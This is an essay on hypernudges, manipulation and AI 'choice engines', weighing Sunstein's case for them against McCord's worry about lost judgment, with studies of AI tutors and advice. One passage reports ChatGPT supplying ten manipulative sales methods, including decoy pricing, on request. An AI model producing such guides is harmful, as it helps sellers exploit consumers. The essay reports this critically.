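The shop chose a time when Carl was bad at telling good offers from bad ones. The offer it made him was good, and he lost nothing by accepting it. But he would probably have bought the guitar at the inflated price too, so the good result came more from the shop's restraint than from his own judgement.

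An ordinary advertisement also reaches some people when they are tired, and if Carl had happened to see one at midnight, his judgement would have been equally poor. So his decision can be less autonomous without anybody wronging him. But the shop looked for the moment when his judgement was weak and used it, which gives him a complaint against the shop that he wouldn't have against an ordinary advertiser.

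### Dependence on unchecked power

Pettit's concern with security suggests a third account, on which a person lacks freedom if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. Autonomy then depends on her position relative to other people as well as on what goes on in her mind.

The navigation company has some power over Omar's route but little over his destination, because he would notice if he ended up somewhere else. He can also switch to a rival app. He is less likely to notice smaller interference, such as a slower route. Mills cites a report that Google Maps sends some drivers on slower routes to collect data about poorly mapped roads.

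Lena is more exposed because the company could begin to favour clips from firms that pay it, and her list would look as plain as before. Something like this happened to Uber drivers, according to research by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat discussed in *Invisible Influence* (Susser, 2019). Uber used to show drivers a coloured map of demand with the exact bonus they could earn in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to head for the red areas could carry on doing so without knowing what they would earn. They had formed this habit while the map served them well, and the company could then use the habit for its own purposes.

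Ruehle (2023), in *The Moral Permissibility of Digital Nudging in the Workplace*, likewise warns that digital nudges can expose employees to arbitrary domination. This account fits employees especially well because changing jobs is much harder than changing apps.

In *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, Sætra and Mills think the more traditional idea of liberty as freedom from interference can also explain what is wrong with some personalised nudges. They count psychological interference, which can be coercive or manipulative, as a real restriction. But their approach gives Lena less to object to as long as the feed only brings her what she wants, while Pettit's lets her object already because of what the company could do later.

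That makes the objection from power very broad. We also depend on doctors and car mechanics, who know things we don't and could take advantage of us. We mostly accept this because rivals, professional rules and courts keep them in check. So the objection applies only to steering that lacks such checks. Better prediction doesn't answer it, because a company that can predict Lena perfectly has more power over her than one that often guesses wrong.

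### Manipulation as hidden influence

One of Yeung's two main charges against hypernudges is that companies may use them for illegitimate purposes. One of her examples is Facebook's experiment on the emotions in users' posts. Facebook defended it as an attempt to improve its service, but five months after the experiment became public, its chief technology officer admitted that the company had mishandled it.

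Her other objection is that nudges are deceptive when they exploit weaknesses in people's thinking. Such nudges bypass people's reasoning, she argues, and so show contempt for them as people who can run their own lives, even if the purpose is good. She worries more on both counts because companies such as Google and Facebook have enormous power, and she doesn't think that notifying users and asking for their consent solves the problem.

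Only the objection that a nudge deceives people clearly applies when the nudge fits the person's wishes, and that objection doesn't apply to navigation, Yeung's own model of a hypernudge. Omar asked for directions, knows he is getting them and can ignore them. The app saves him the work of planning a route without exploiting any weakness. Constantly adapting a system to a person therefore doesn't have to involve contempt for them.

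Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer a narrower account. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if she isn't aware and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion are open, since people usually know when someone is arguing with or threatening them. Lying is one way to manipulate, but a person who wants a partner to clean the house can also play on the partner's guilt without saying anything false.

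On this account, some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. Nutrition labels are open and help people think. Putting healthy food at eye level is "plausibly manipulative" because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice, although the benefit may justify it.

Omar's app is not manipulative by this definition, and Carl's offer almost certainly is. Susser and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they feel worst. Lena's case is less clear. The company hides the ranking, but a taste for cookery clips isn't a vulnerability. Her habit of taking whatever is at the top might be one, and the feed relies on it much as the cafeteria relies on people taking what is at eye level. Whether the feed exploits that habit depends on whether a person's weakness can be exploited for their own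 benefit.

Susser argues that habit can also hide an influence that was once obvious, because we stop noticing technologies when we get used to them, just as a carpenter pays attention to the nail and not the hammer. His example is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When a user walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the decline beside "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. He says people influenced in this way act for reasons they don't understand and therefore can't endorse.

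But someone can stop noticing a tool and still know what it does. Omar may pay no attention to his phone as an object, yet he could say why he turned left. The Garmin user might be unable to explain why she thought of buying a sleep programme, because the advertisement looked like health advice.

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation harms people even when it leads them more effectively toward ends they have chosen. They ask us to imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. He would be happy, but he might be confused and suspicious about why. A well-meaning manipulator can improve a man's life while making him "opaque to himself". In support, they cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who says he wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better.

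These examples support different objections. The man's confusion would end if someone explained what had happened, so the harm depends on secrecy. But Scanlon could watch a decorator make every purchase and still not get what he wants, a flat that reflects his own taste. Lena could make the same complaint about a fully disclosed feed if she enjoys discovering films for herself. Omar probably couldn't, because few people want their route to their sister's house to express who they are.

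### Reasoning well under a nudge

Some philosophers, including Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys, define nudges partly by their use of "a-rational" psychological mechanisms. Parmer objects that such definitions settle in advance whether nudged people reason badly. He says instead that nudges work through people's dispositions to use simple rules when they decide, and that many of these rules are good. One is to take the first option that is good enough. Another is to do nothing if you don't have enough information to choose well, which could explain why people stay with defaults.

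In one of Parmer's examples, a surgeon wants a patient to agree to a difficult operation. She could say that four in five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five still have it. Either way, she would tell him about the feeding tube and the painful recovery. If she uses the more encouraging wording and he agrees, he may still have reasoned well. For Parmer, it matters that people can set a simple rule aside when they see a better way to decide.

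Lena's habit of watching the clips at the top is a sensible rule, and it becomes more sensible as the feed gets better at predicting her taste. Carl may also have a sensible rule, such as buying something he has long wanted when the price looks right. But at midnight he is less likely to notice that the rule doesn't fit the occasion, so the shop's timing weakens the flexibility that Parmer's defence depends on.

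Parmer thinks his defence leaves a different danger. A designer who knows that people guide themselves sensibly can use this to lead them toward the designer's own ends. If the top clip in Lena's feed is nearly always good, it is reasonable for her to trust it, and a firm will pay more to have its clip there. Her good reasoning doesn't protect her, because it leads her to trust the feed.

Defenders of nudges can also accept that many nudges work on unreflective habits but deny that this usually matters. Some nudges, like Edna's pension default, help people reach goals they have set themselves. If a diner has no preference between two dishes, the arrangement of the counter will influence her with or without a nudge, and removing the nudge won't make her stop and think. Her concern for animals or her budget may rule out some dishes, but it leaves her free to take any of the others. A nudge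 from one acceptable dish to another hardly takes away control of her life.

This is a good defence of Lena's feed, but its weakness is that it would let the company always steer her to whichever acceptable clip earned it the most. She would have no complaint about any particular clip. Over a year, though, her viewing would closely follow the company's interests, and she might well mind that if she knew.

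### What disclosure can fix

If secrecy is the problem, companies could tell people about their nudges. Mills lists experiments in which disclosed nudges still worked, including one with healthy food at a train station. These results undermine the excuse that a nudge has to be secret to succeed, at least for simple nudges.

They also suggest that disclosure may not protect people much. Suppose the shop tells Carl, "We are sending this now because you seem tired and are more likely to buy." He might buy the guitar anyway. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the shop is no longer manipulating him, since it has hidden nothing. But if he is still as likely to overpay by $200, the warning hasn't restored his judgement. Susser and colleagues accept that a notice alone doesn't neutralise manipulation. People would also need to understand who is trying to influence them, how and why.

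### Companies and governments

Ivanković and Engelen (2023), in *Market nudges and autonomy*, argue that nudges by companies threaten autonomy more than nudges by governments do. Government nudges are supposed to be mild and to serve people's interests as those people see them, and officials should be able to justify them in public. These principles don't bind companies. Companies also have more practice at nudging and a stronger incentive to do it, since they can't pass laws or raise taxes. Ivanković and Engelen also describe what they call stacking, where people face so many company nudges at once that resisting one still leaves many others.

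One of their examples comes from the psychologist Dan Ariely. *The Economist* offered a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and both together for $125. Of 100 students, 84 chose the combined subscription, 16 chose the web and none chose print alone. When Ariely removed the print-only option, which had made the combined subscription look like a bargain, only 32 chose the combined subscription and 68 chose the web.

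Ivanković and Engelen distinguish such nudging-to-sell from selling-a-nudge, in which the nudge is part of what the customer wants. They see nothing wrong with selling a fitness tracker that reminds its owner to exercise, because the buyer knows about the reminders and agrees to them. Omar's app is like the tracker, and Carl's offer is a clear case of nudging-to-sell. A feed can be both. Its users want a good selection of clips, while the company may want to sell their attention to advertisers. Even if the clips suit Lena, we can't tell from that which purpose shaped a particular ranking.

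The comparison with governments is a little unfair, because it compares the principles governments should follow with how companies behave. Officials can ignore those principles, and it is easier to leave a shop than a country. But the argument is right about a danger in Carl's case that is hard to see from one good purchase. Buying the guitar happened to serve both Carl and the shop. The same software will also time offers for things he doesn't want and can't afford.

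### Moral choices and anticipatory design

Simion (2025), in *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, raises an objection that would apply even if every prediction were correct. Citing Isabel Richards's 2025 article *Hypernudging: A Threat to Moral Autonomy?*, Simion describes hypernudges as highlighting some options and hiding others without direct coercion. In Simion's view, moral autonomy requires some distance from one's own impulses. People need time to question what they want, weigh competing reasons and face disagreement. Systems that anticipate people's wishes remove this friction, so following a suggestion comes to feel like making a judgement.

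The argument is stronger for some choices than for others. Friction has almost no value when Omar is choosing between two motorways. But suppose he has quarrelled with his sister, and an app correctly predicts the apology he would write after an hour's thought. He reads it, agrees with every word and sends it. His sister receives the same message either way, but she may care a great deal about whether he spent that hour thinking about her, because the thinking is part of what people want from an apology.

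Simion's broader claim, that predictive systems are weakening people's capacity for moral judgement, needs evidence that the argument doesn't supply. We would have to know how much people reflected on similar choices before they had such systems. Simion accepts that moral agency survives, and that conversation and community life still provide friction. This makes the claim more plausible, but also harder to test. (Whether people lose skill in choosing is a related question that experiments can address.)

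Simion's point about navigation is stronger. Apps such as Google Maps and Waze can send traffic through residential streets, exposing residents to noise and pollution without giving them a say. Omar may get exactly the journey he wanted while the residents have good reason to complain. Their complaint isn't about his autonomy, and an app that predicted his wishes better might only make their problem worse.

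One could also object on Omar's behalf that he might have gone the long way round to avoid driving past a school if he had realised he had a choice. An app based on his considered choice would take this into account, but one based only on his destination and the assumption that he wants to get there fast will not.

### The burdens of a system that keeps learning

Even people who like the results of a hypernudge may bear considerable burdens to get them. Mills describes three such burdens, and better predictions would not reduce all of them.

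The *burden of avoidance* arises because declining one suggestion brings another. If declining a suggestion takes effort *c* and the system makes *n* suggestions before the person accepts one or leaves, declining them all takes effort *nc*. Mills quotes Marijke Lanzing's observation that people can't opt out of hypernudges "without quitting the service altogether". Switching off a map is easy, but leaving a social network can mean losing touch with friends.

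Perfect prediction would make *n* zero for Lena, since she would never want to decline a clip. She might still want to turn the ranking off and look around for herself. A system that predicted only which clips she liked wouldn't allow for this.

The *burden of understanding* is the difficulty of finding out how the system works. One proposal is to let users decide what their feed takes into account. In Mills's simplified version, each post gets a score,

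Score = *Ax* + *By* + *Cz*,

where *x*, *y* and *z* might be the number of likes, how recent the post is, and how similar it is to posts the user has engaged with before. The user sets the weights *A*, *B* and *C*, which add up to 100 per cent. Even this would be hard to understand, because she wouldn't know how the company measures similarity or how other people's behaviour affects the likes. Real systems are far more complicated. In 2013, the engineer in charge of Facebook's feed said that it used up to 100,000 variables. If users could adjust five of them, the company would still have decided which five.

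More accurate predictions wouldn't make such a system easier to understand. For Omar this hardly matters, since he can judge the app by whether he arrives on time. It matters more to Lena, who has no simple way to check whether the company has begun to serve someone else.

People bear the *burden of experimentation* while the system learns. TikTok, for example, periodically shows users videos they may not like to find out more about them. A system that already knew everything about Lena would not need to do this, but it would have had to experiment on her or on people like her to get there, and it would have to start again whenever her tastes changed.

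### Which objections survive perfect prediction

Suppose a system could predict without error which option a person would choose on reflection.

| Objection | What it depends on | With perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It steers people to the wrong option | Error | Disappears |
| People have to keep declining suggestions | Error | Disappears |
| It experiments on people | Error | Disappears once it has learned |
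| People can't tell why they chose as they did | Secrecy | Remains until the company explains |
| A seller picks moments of poor judgement | Conflict of interest | Remains |
| A company could change the target at will | Lack of checks on its power | Remains, and may get worse |
| Other people bear the costs | Conflict between users and others | Remains |
| The person wanted to choose for herself | How much she values choosing | Remains |

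The last objection applies even without secrecy or a conflict of interest, but only to choices that people care about making. It also suggests that predicting the right option is too narrow an aim, because people have wishes about how they choose as well as about what they get. Scanlon doesn't want a decorator, so a system that took all his wishes into account would let him choose his own furniture.

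Carl, too, might have wanted the offer to come in the afternoon, when he could think about it properly. The shop could easily have predicted that. But of every hundred customers like him, 90 buy if the offer comes at midnight and 60 buy if it comes in the afternoon, so the shop would lose 30 sales by respecting their wishes about timing.

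## Choice engines and practice in choosing

The shop used what it knew about Carl to sell more guitars. Thaler and Sunstein hope that choice engines can use the same sort of data to help customers instead. These tools take information about a person and recommend the option that suits them best. Critics worry about choice engines that exploit their users, but also about ones that work well, because people who always get good recommendations may stop practising choosing.

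### From fine print to AI

Choice engines began as a remedy for disclosures that people don't read. *Smart Disclosure*, a set of slides by Thaler from about 2012, describes a trick that organisers played on 300 civil servants before a White House conference. They sent out a long disclosure about lunch, and 80 per cent ordered the "healthy" option without reading the disclosure. According to the small print, this could mean a bean sprout and soy cheese sandwich on gluten-free soda bread. The organisers also included a possible reward for careful readers in the small print, and 1 per cent responded.

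Thaler proposed that companies give customers their prices and records of their own usage in a form that computers can read. A customer could upload the file to an independent website, which would compare products for her. For a mortgage, the site could flag dangerous terms and look for better loans given her income and credit score. Thaler and Tucker (2013) presented the idea to business readers in *Smarter Information, Smarter Consumers*, arguing that regulators need to interfere less when consumers understand what they are buying. Thaler also wanted the websites to be unbiased and to publish how they make money, and he thought the government might have to audit them.

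This kind of engine mostly does arithmetic. It can calculate which phone tariff would have been cheapest for last year's calls, and nobody would dispute the answer. Sunstein wants to use AI for choices that also depend on a person's tastes and circumstances.

### Sunstein's case

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) describes someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a battery. A choice engine finds the models that fit. He argues in four steps that such tools could make people much better off while leaving them free to choose.

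People lack information and make mistakes that harm their future selves. Economists call these harms internalities. Sunstein's main example is present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. Suppose an efficient car costs $1,500 more than another and saves fuel worth $3,000 in today's money. Those buyers would pay only $480 to $1,170 extra for it, so they would turn it down and miss a net saving of $1,500.

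AI could correct such mistakes person by person. Sunstein starts from the experiments on calorie labels, energy reports and sugary drinks, in which the same nudge helped some people and harmed others. A choice engine could point out fuel savings to car buyers who overlook them, and recommend something else to a buyer who hardly drives.

A choice engine can recommend an option and leave the others open. It might label three cars "Good", "Better" and "Best", or show a single car as "Best For You" and display the rest on request.

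Sunstein concludes that welfare rises and people keep their autonomy. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he adds that choice engines can respect people's dignity, and he places these engines in the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. He emphasises Mill and Hayek's view that people should choose for themselves because of what they know.

The evidence for the first step is mixed, as Sunstein accepts. Some studies find that car buyers respond strongly to petrol prices, and that giving them more information about fuel economy doesn't change what they buy. An engine that treated everyone as present-biased would therefore correct some people who had made no mistake.

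The third step depends on the engine's design. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it asks "are you sure you want to?" or requires extra clicks before someone can pick a pension plan with high fees, and highly paternalistic if it blocks the plan. He favours a lot of freedom of choice, but treats it as a presumption that serious harm to welfare could override. So his welfare standard doesn't by itself guarantee that the options stay open.

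Some research on personal finance supports his optimism. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice was weaker on how to adjust after a sudden change in income. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, its quality also varied substantially with the prompts people wrote. To get good advice, then, a person needs some judgment about what matters in her situation.

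### What could go wrong

Sunstein grants that a choice engine might rely on crude cues such as age and income, and so treat different people alike. It might also have biases. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports experiments in which superficial cues easily influenced the choices of AI shopping agents. An engine could therefore correct a shopper's bias toward bold packaging but introduce a different bias.

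The designers of choice engines may not want to help consumers at all. Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it supplied ten methods along with some ethical warnings. One method was to show customers luxury models first so that the target car seemed cheap. Another was to add a slightly more expensive but less attractive car as a decoy. Sunstein wants the law to protect consumers, for instance by restricting hidden fees and options that are worse than another option in every respect.

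An honest engine can still reveal how much its user would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave an AI buyer a written description of a consumer and let it talk to a seller. The seller's side could infer almost exactly how much the consumer would pay from the conversation alone. The buyer did not need to disclose a budget, because speaking for a particular kind of person was enough to reveal it. The more information an engine has about what a car is worth to someone, the more it could reveal to a dealer who sets a different price for each customer.

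### Choosing not to choose

Sunstein argues that making people choose for themselves, one possible response to these risks, can also be paternalistic. Suppose a worker would rather spend the evening with her children and let an expert pick her pension fund. If her employer makes her study the funds because it thinks the exercise will do her good, it overrides her wishes for her own sake.

The argument works well against banning choice engines as a way to improve people's character. It doesn't show that using one is wise, since a critic can warn people about a habit without forbidding it.

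It also assumes that the worker can take the decision back later. Mill did not think freedom included the right to sell oneself into slavery, because that would use freedom to give it up. Letting software pick a pension fund is nothing like slavery, and the worker can change her mind next year. The comparison would become more relevant if years of delegation left her unable to judge whether to switch funds.

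### McCord's objection

Brendan McCord argues that this is what would happen. His reply to "Liberal AI", the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, supposes that choice engines do what Sunstein hopes. The argument has four premises:

1. People develop judgment by making choices.
2. An engine that weighs the options for someone takes away that practice.
3. The engine also determines what counts as a bias, and so what the person "really" wants.
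4. As she follows its recommendations, she comes to agree with it, while her own judgment gets weaker.

McCord concludes that a person who relies on a choice engine will still have every option but will have lost the ability to use her freedom well. She will also be easy for a manipulative engine to exploit, because she is used to deferring and no longer notices bad advice.

The first premise comes from Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances best, an argument that better-informed software could weaken. But he also thought that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, "are improved only by being used", and that someone who acts from custom gets no practice in working out what is best or in wanting it. McCord reports that Sunstein describes the words of *On Liberty* as being about knowledge but its "music" as "romantic", and thinks Sunstein then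 addresses only the argument about knowledge.

### Does choosing build judgment?

Practice improves judgment most when people soon find out how well they chose. Someone who cooks every day quickly learns which recipes she likes, but a person who takes out two mortgages in her life, and never sees what the rejected loans would have cost, may learn very little from either. Mill's comparison with muscles also suggests a limit, since training the arms does little for the legs, and choosing a phone tariff may not prepare anyone to choose a career.

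We also have to compare the engine with what people do without it. A man who buys the same make of car as his father isn't weighing his options, and by Mill's standard he is following custom. An engine that asked how far he drives and how much he cares about comfort might give him more practice in choosing.

Whether an engine removes practice therefore depends on what it leaves for the user to do. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 people could instruct an AI to choose between lotteries for them, either by letting it learn from their earlier choices or by writing a description of what they wanted. Writing the description makes a person think about her priorities. If the AI learns from her past choices instead, she has nothing more to do, and it may copy her mistakes.

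Leaving people more of the work of choosing also exposes them to mistakes. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an assistant that shows a shopper the two best products for her and an agent that buys the best one. The shopper who compares the two may pick the worse one because a feature catches her eye. The agent avoids that error, but she gets no practice in comparing products.

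### Who decides what is a bias?

Suppose Ruth and Nadia both turn down the efficient car. Ruth hasn't thought about fuel. Nadia knows the figures, but the pleasure of driving the other car is worth an extra $2,000 to her. Ruth has lost $1,500, while Nadia is $500 better off than if she had bought the efficient car. An engine that has data only on their purchases can't tell them apart, and if it treats both decisions as present bias, it will give Nadia bad advice.

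McCord goes too far in saying that the engine necessarily settles such questions. With phone tariffs, the prices settle them. Nadia can settle hers by saying that she likes the other car, provided the designers let her answer count. The difficulty is greatest for people without a firm preference to report, such as the cafeteria customer who takes whatever is at the front of the counter.

The recommendation people receive may depend a good deal on which software they use. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which two models from the same company advised people in Korea on the same eleven products. GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios and GPT-4o more conservative ones. A saver with no clear attitude to risk could easily accept either recommendation as what she would choose if she were better informed.

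Sunstein suggests that people could choose their engine, for example a "Keep It Simple" or a "Tell Me Everything" version. But he also suggests that AI might set each person's default to the version they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. Somebody would then have to decide what counts as a bias before the user saw the cars.

### Agreement and dependence

The user's preferences and the engine's recommendations could come to match because the engine has learned what she wants, because she has learned from it, or because its recommendations have changed her tastes, as with the listener whose preference drifted toward the service's mix. Only some of these causes are bad. For example, she might have come to agree with the engine's pension recommendations because it explained the fees clearly.

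Agreement on a decision can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines this in an experiment with three AI advisers. One matches a participant's values in both its decision and its reasons, one only in its decision, and one only in its reasons. A user who looks only at the recommendation can't tell the first two apart, although the two may give her different advice next time.

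McCord describes dependence as a ratchet. The better a choice engine is, the more sensible it is for a user to defer to it, and the less practice she gets at choosing. Some invented numbers illustrate when this would leave her worse off. Suppose she now chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, and would keep that skill if she went on choosing for herself. The engine is right 90 per cent of the time, but after ten years of relying on it, her unaided record would fall to 60 per cent.

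| Situation after ten years | She has kept choosing for herself | She has relied on the engine |
|---|---|---|
| The engine works well | 80% | 90% |
| The engine is unavailable | 80% | 60% |
| The engine now serves a seller, and she doesn't notice | 80% | 30% |

If the only danger is that the engine is sometimes unavailable, she does better by relying on it unless that happens for more than a third of her choices. If the danger is that it secretly serves a seller, she does worse by relying on it once that affects more than a sixth of them. So a loss of skill doesn't automatically outweigh the benefits, but it makes an untrustworthy engine much more dangerous. The table leaves out the option of making some choices herself to stay in practice.

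McCord values judgment as a safeguard against bad software, but he also thinks that working out what to want is part of governing oneself, even if the engine never fails. Someone who shares this ideal could reasonably accept worse choices for its sake, but Sunstein could reply that she should be free to decide how far to pursue it.

McCord also draws on Hayek, who valued markets partly because people discover things by taking part in them. This is a problem for the engine as well as its users. If everybody bought the recommended bicycle, nobody would find out that an unfashionable one was better for hilly towns, and the engine would have no data to learn this from.

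### Doctors, guidebooks and friends

McCord's argument that good advice weakens judgment need not count against consulting a doctor. Most patients get no practice in diagnosis and are no worse off for it. A patient who relies on her doctor to estimate the risks of an operation can still decide for herself what matters to her, such as whether a longer life is worth a painful recovery.

A guidebook leaves the reader even more to do, since it gives everybody the same list of restaurants. A friend may recommend one restaurant, but friends disagree with each other and aren't available for every decision. McCord worries about a single kind of adviser that covers cars, insurance, medical treatment and careers. He says one consultation has a trivial effect, and the harm comes from relying on a choice engine for every significant choice over many years. His objection therefore gives little reason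 to avoid using one just to choose a fridge.

Delegating the choice of a fridge might even give people more practice in choosing. A parent who saves three hours on insurance could spend them visiting schools with her daughter, and so practice making a decision she cares about, or she could spend them watching television. Mill's argument depends on how much careful choosing she does overall, which we can't work out from the number of choices she delegates.

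Some decisions are worth practising because they involve other people. Myra Cheng, who studies flattering AI advice, worries that it will weaken people's social skills because it makes friction with others so easy to avoid (Stanford, 2026). People can let software choose their broadband for life without missing much, but they have to make some unsuccessful apologies to learn how to apologise.

### Students who practised with ChatGPT

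McCord's main evidence that people lose skill is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025), which tested AI tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

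The researchers randomly divided the classes into three groups for the practice period. One used only books and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
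|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. McCord reports both figures but leaves out GPT Tutor, which more than doubled practice scores and whose users did about as well in the exam as students who had no AI. The harm therefore depended on the tool's design, but neither version improved exam results.

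Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed students mainly because they used it as a crutch and asked it for solutions. It might also have taught them mistakes, since it gave the right answer only about half the time. But on problems where it made more errors, students' practice scores fell sharply while their results on the matching exam questions changed much less. The researchers can't be sure how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from its hints, because it also had the correct answers.

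The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. This supports McCord's worry about opting out, because people who don't notice that they are losing practice have no reason to stop using the engine.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found similar effects in adults after about ten minutes. In three experiments, they randomly gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. The assistant, GPT-5, had the correct solutions from the start, so wrong answers can't explain the results.

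| Experiment | Solved without help: had AI earlier | Solved without help: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded people who had solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand to avoid this problem. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

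In that experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent for the group without AI. This does not show that hints are harmless, because participants decided for themselves how to use the assistant. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent. Neither they nor the group without AI had any help from it, so some of the difference between them must come from the kind of person who ignores the assistant.

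Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. But their participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and had just lost a convenient tool. The researchers tested them immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

### From fractions to cars

These experiments support the claim that people learn less from a task when software does it for them. Working out the total cost of a car is similar to school mathematics. A buyer who always gets that figure from a choice engine will probably be worse at calculating it herself, much as the students were worse at their exam problems.

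They are less informative about the rest of the decision. A fraction problem has the same correct answer for everyone, but Nadia's decision depends partly on how much she enjoys driving, which she has to work out. The school also matched each practice problem to an exam question, and practice outside school seldom matches later choices so closely.

Neither study showed that people lose an ability they already had. The Turkish students failed to learn as much as they could have, and the adults did worse for a few minutes. McCord predicts that a competent chooser will gradually become incompetent. Evidence about skilled workers is closer to this. For example, when discussing deskilling, Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. But without random assignment, other changes in the doctors' work could explain any decline in their skill.

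McCord also mentions experienced programmers who were slower with AI but believed it made them faster. This is evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it isn't evidence about their skill without it.

How an assistant helps seems to matter at least as much as how often people use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, cites earlier work in which the effects depended on whether the AI told people what to do or directed their attention. A choice engine could do either, by labeling a car "Best For You" or by pointing out to Ruth that she hasn't considered fuel and leaving the choice to her.

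### People who ask AI what to do

Experiments on personal advice come closer to the decisions McCord has in mind. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with about 60 per cent of the control group.

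People followed advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. People can follow advice without giving up their own judgment, so this isn't necessarily a sign of deference, though McCord could take it as one. Some participants may already have been planning to see a doctor or update a CV, and others may have thought the suggestion over and agreed with it. The figures also rely on people's own reports of what they did.

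The results are awkward for Sunstein too. Giving the AI personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, and people who received personalised advice reported slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those whose advice was not personalised. But they were no better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt somewhat worse than the control group. A single chat with GPT-4o is a weak test of a choice engine, and a questionnaire about mood might miss the benefit of a better pension. Still, the study shows that people can follow personalised advice without becoming noticeably happier.

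People can also like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some did not discuss it. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. People may already have views on how generous to be, but not on which of eleven pension products to buy.

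None of these experiments tests McCord's main prediction, because they measure whether people take advice, not whether taking it makes them worse at choosing. To test this directly, researchers could randomly give some people a choice engine for a year, then take it away and ask everyone to choose an insurance plan. They could see who picked a plan that was worse than another in every respect, and who could explain what they wanted from a plan. They could also give everyone an engine that secretly favoured one insurer, and see whether the people who had relied on an honest one were slower to notice the bias.

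## Legal tests and design choices

Two European laws restrict steering, such as an adviser secretly favouring one insurer, when it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The laws therefore use a person's unaided choice as the baseline, as experimenters do.

### What people would otherwise have decided

Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a business practice is unfair if it falls short of the care a trader owes its customers and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision and so causes "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". The European Union has since added a definition of "ranking", the relative prominence a trader gives to products, but the test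 for unfairness was the same in September 2026.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act uses almost the same words. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The law firm Freshfields notes that the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. According to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding.

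A system that leads people to their unaided choice passes both tests. The software that correctly predicted Edna would never send in her pension form, and left her out of the plan, did not cause her to make a decision she would not have made otherwise. The software that enrolled her did change the outcome, but it didn't impair her judgement or harm her, so it should pass too. Neither test treats the unaided choice as ideal, since a changed decision counts against a company only if it results from impaired judgement. But neither test covers a company that learns people's bad habits and goes along with them.

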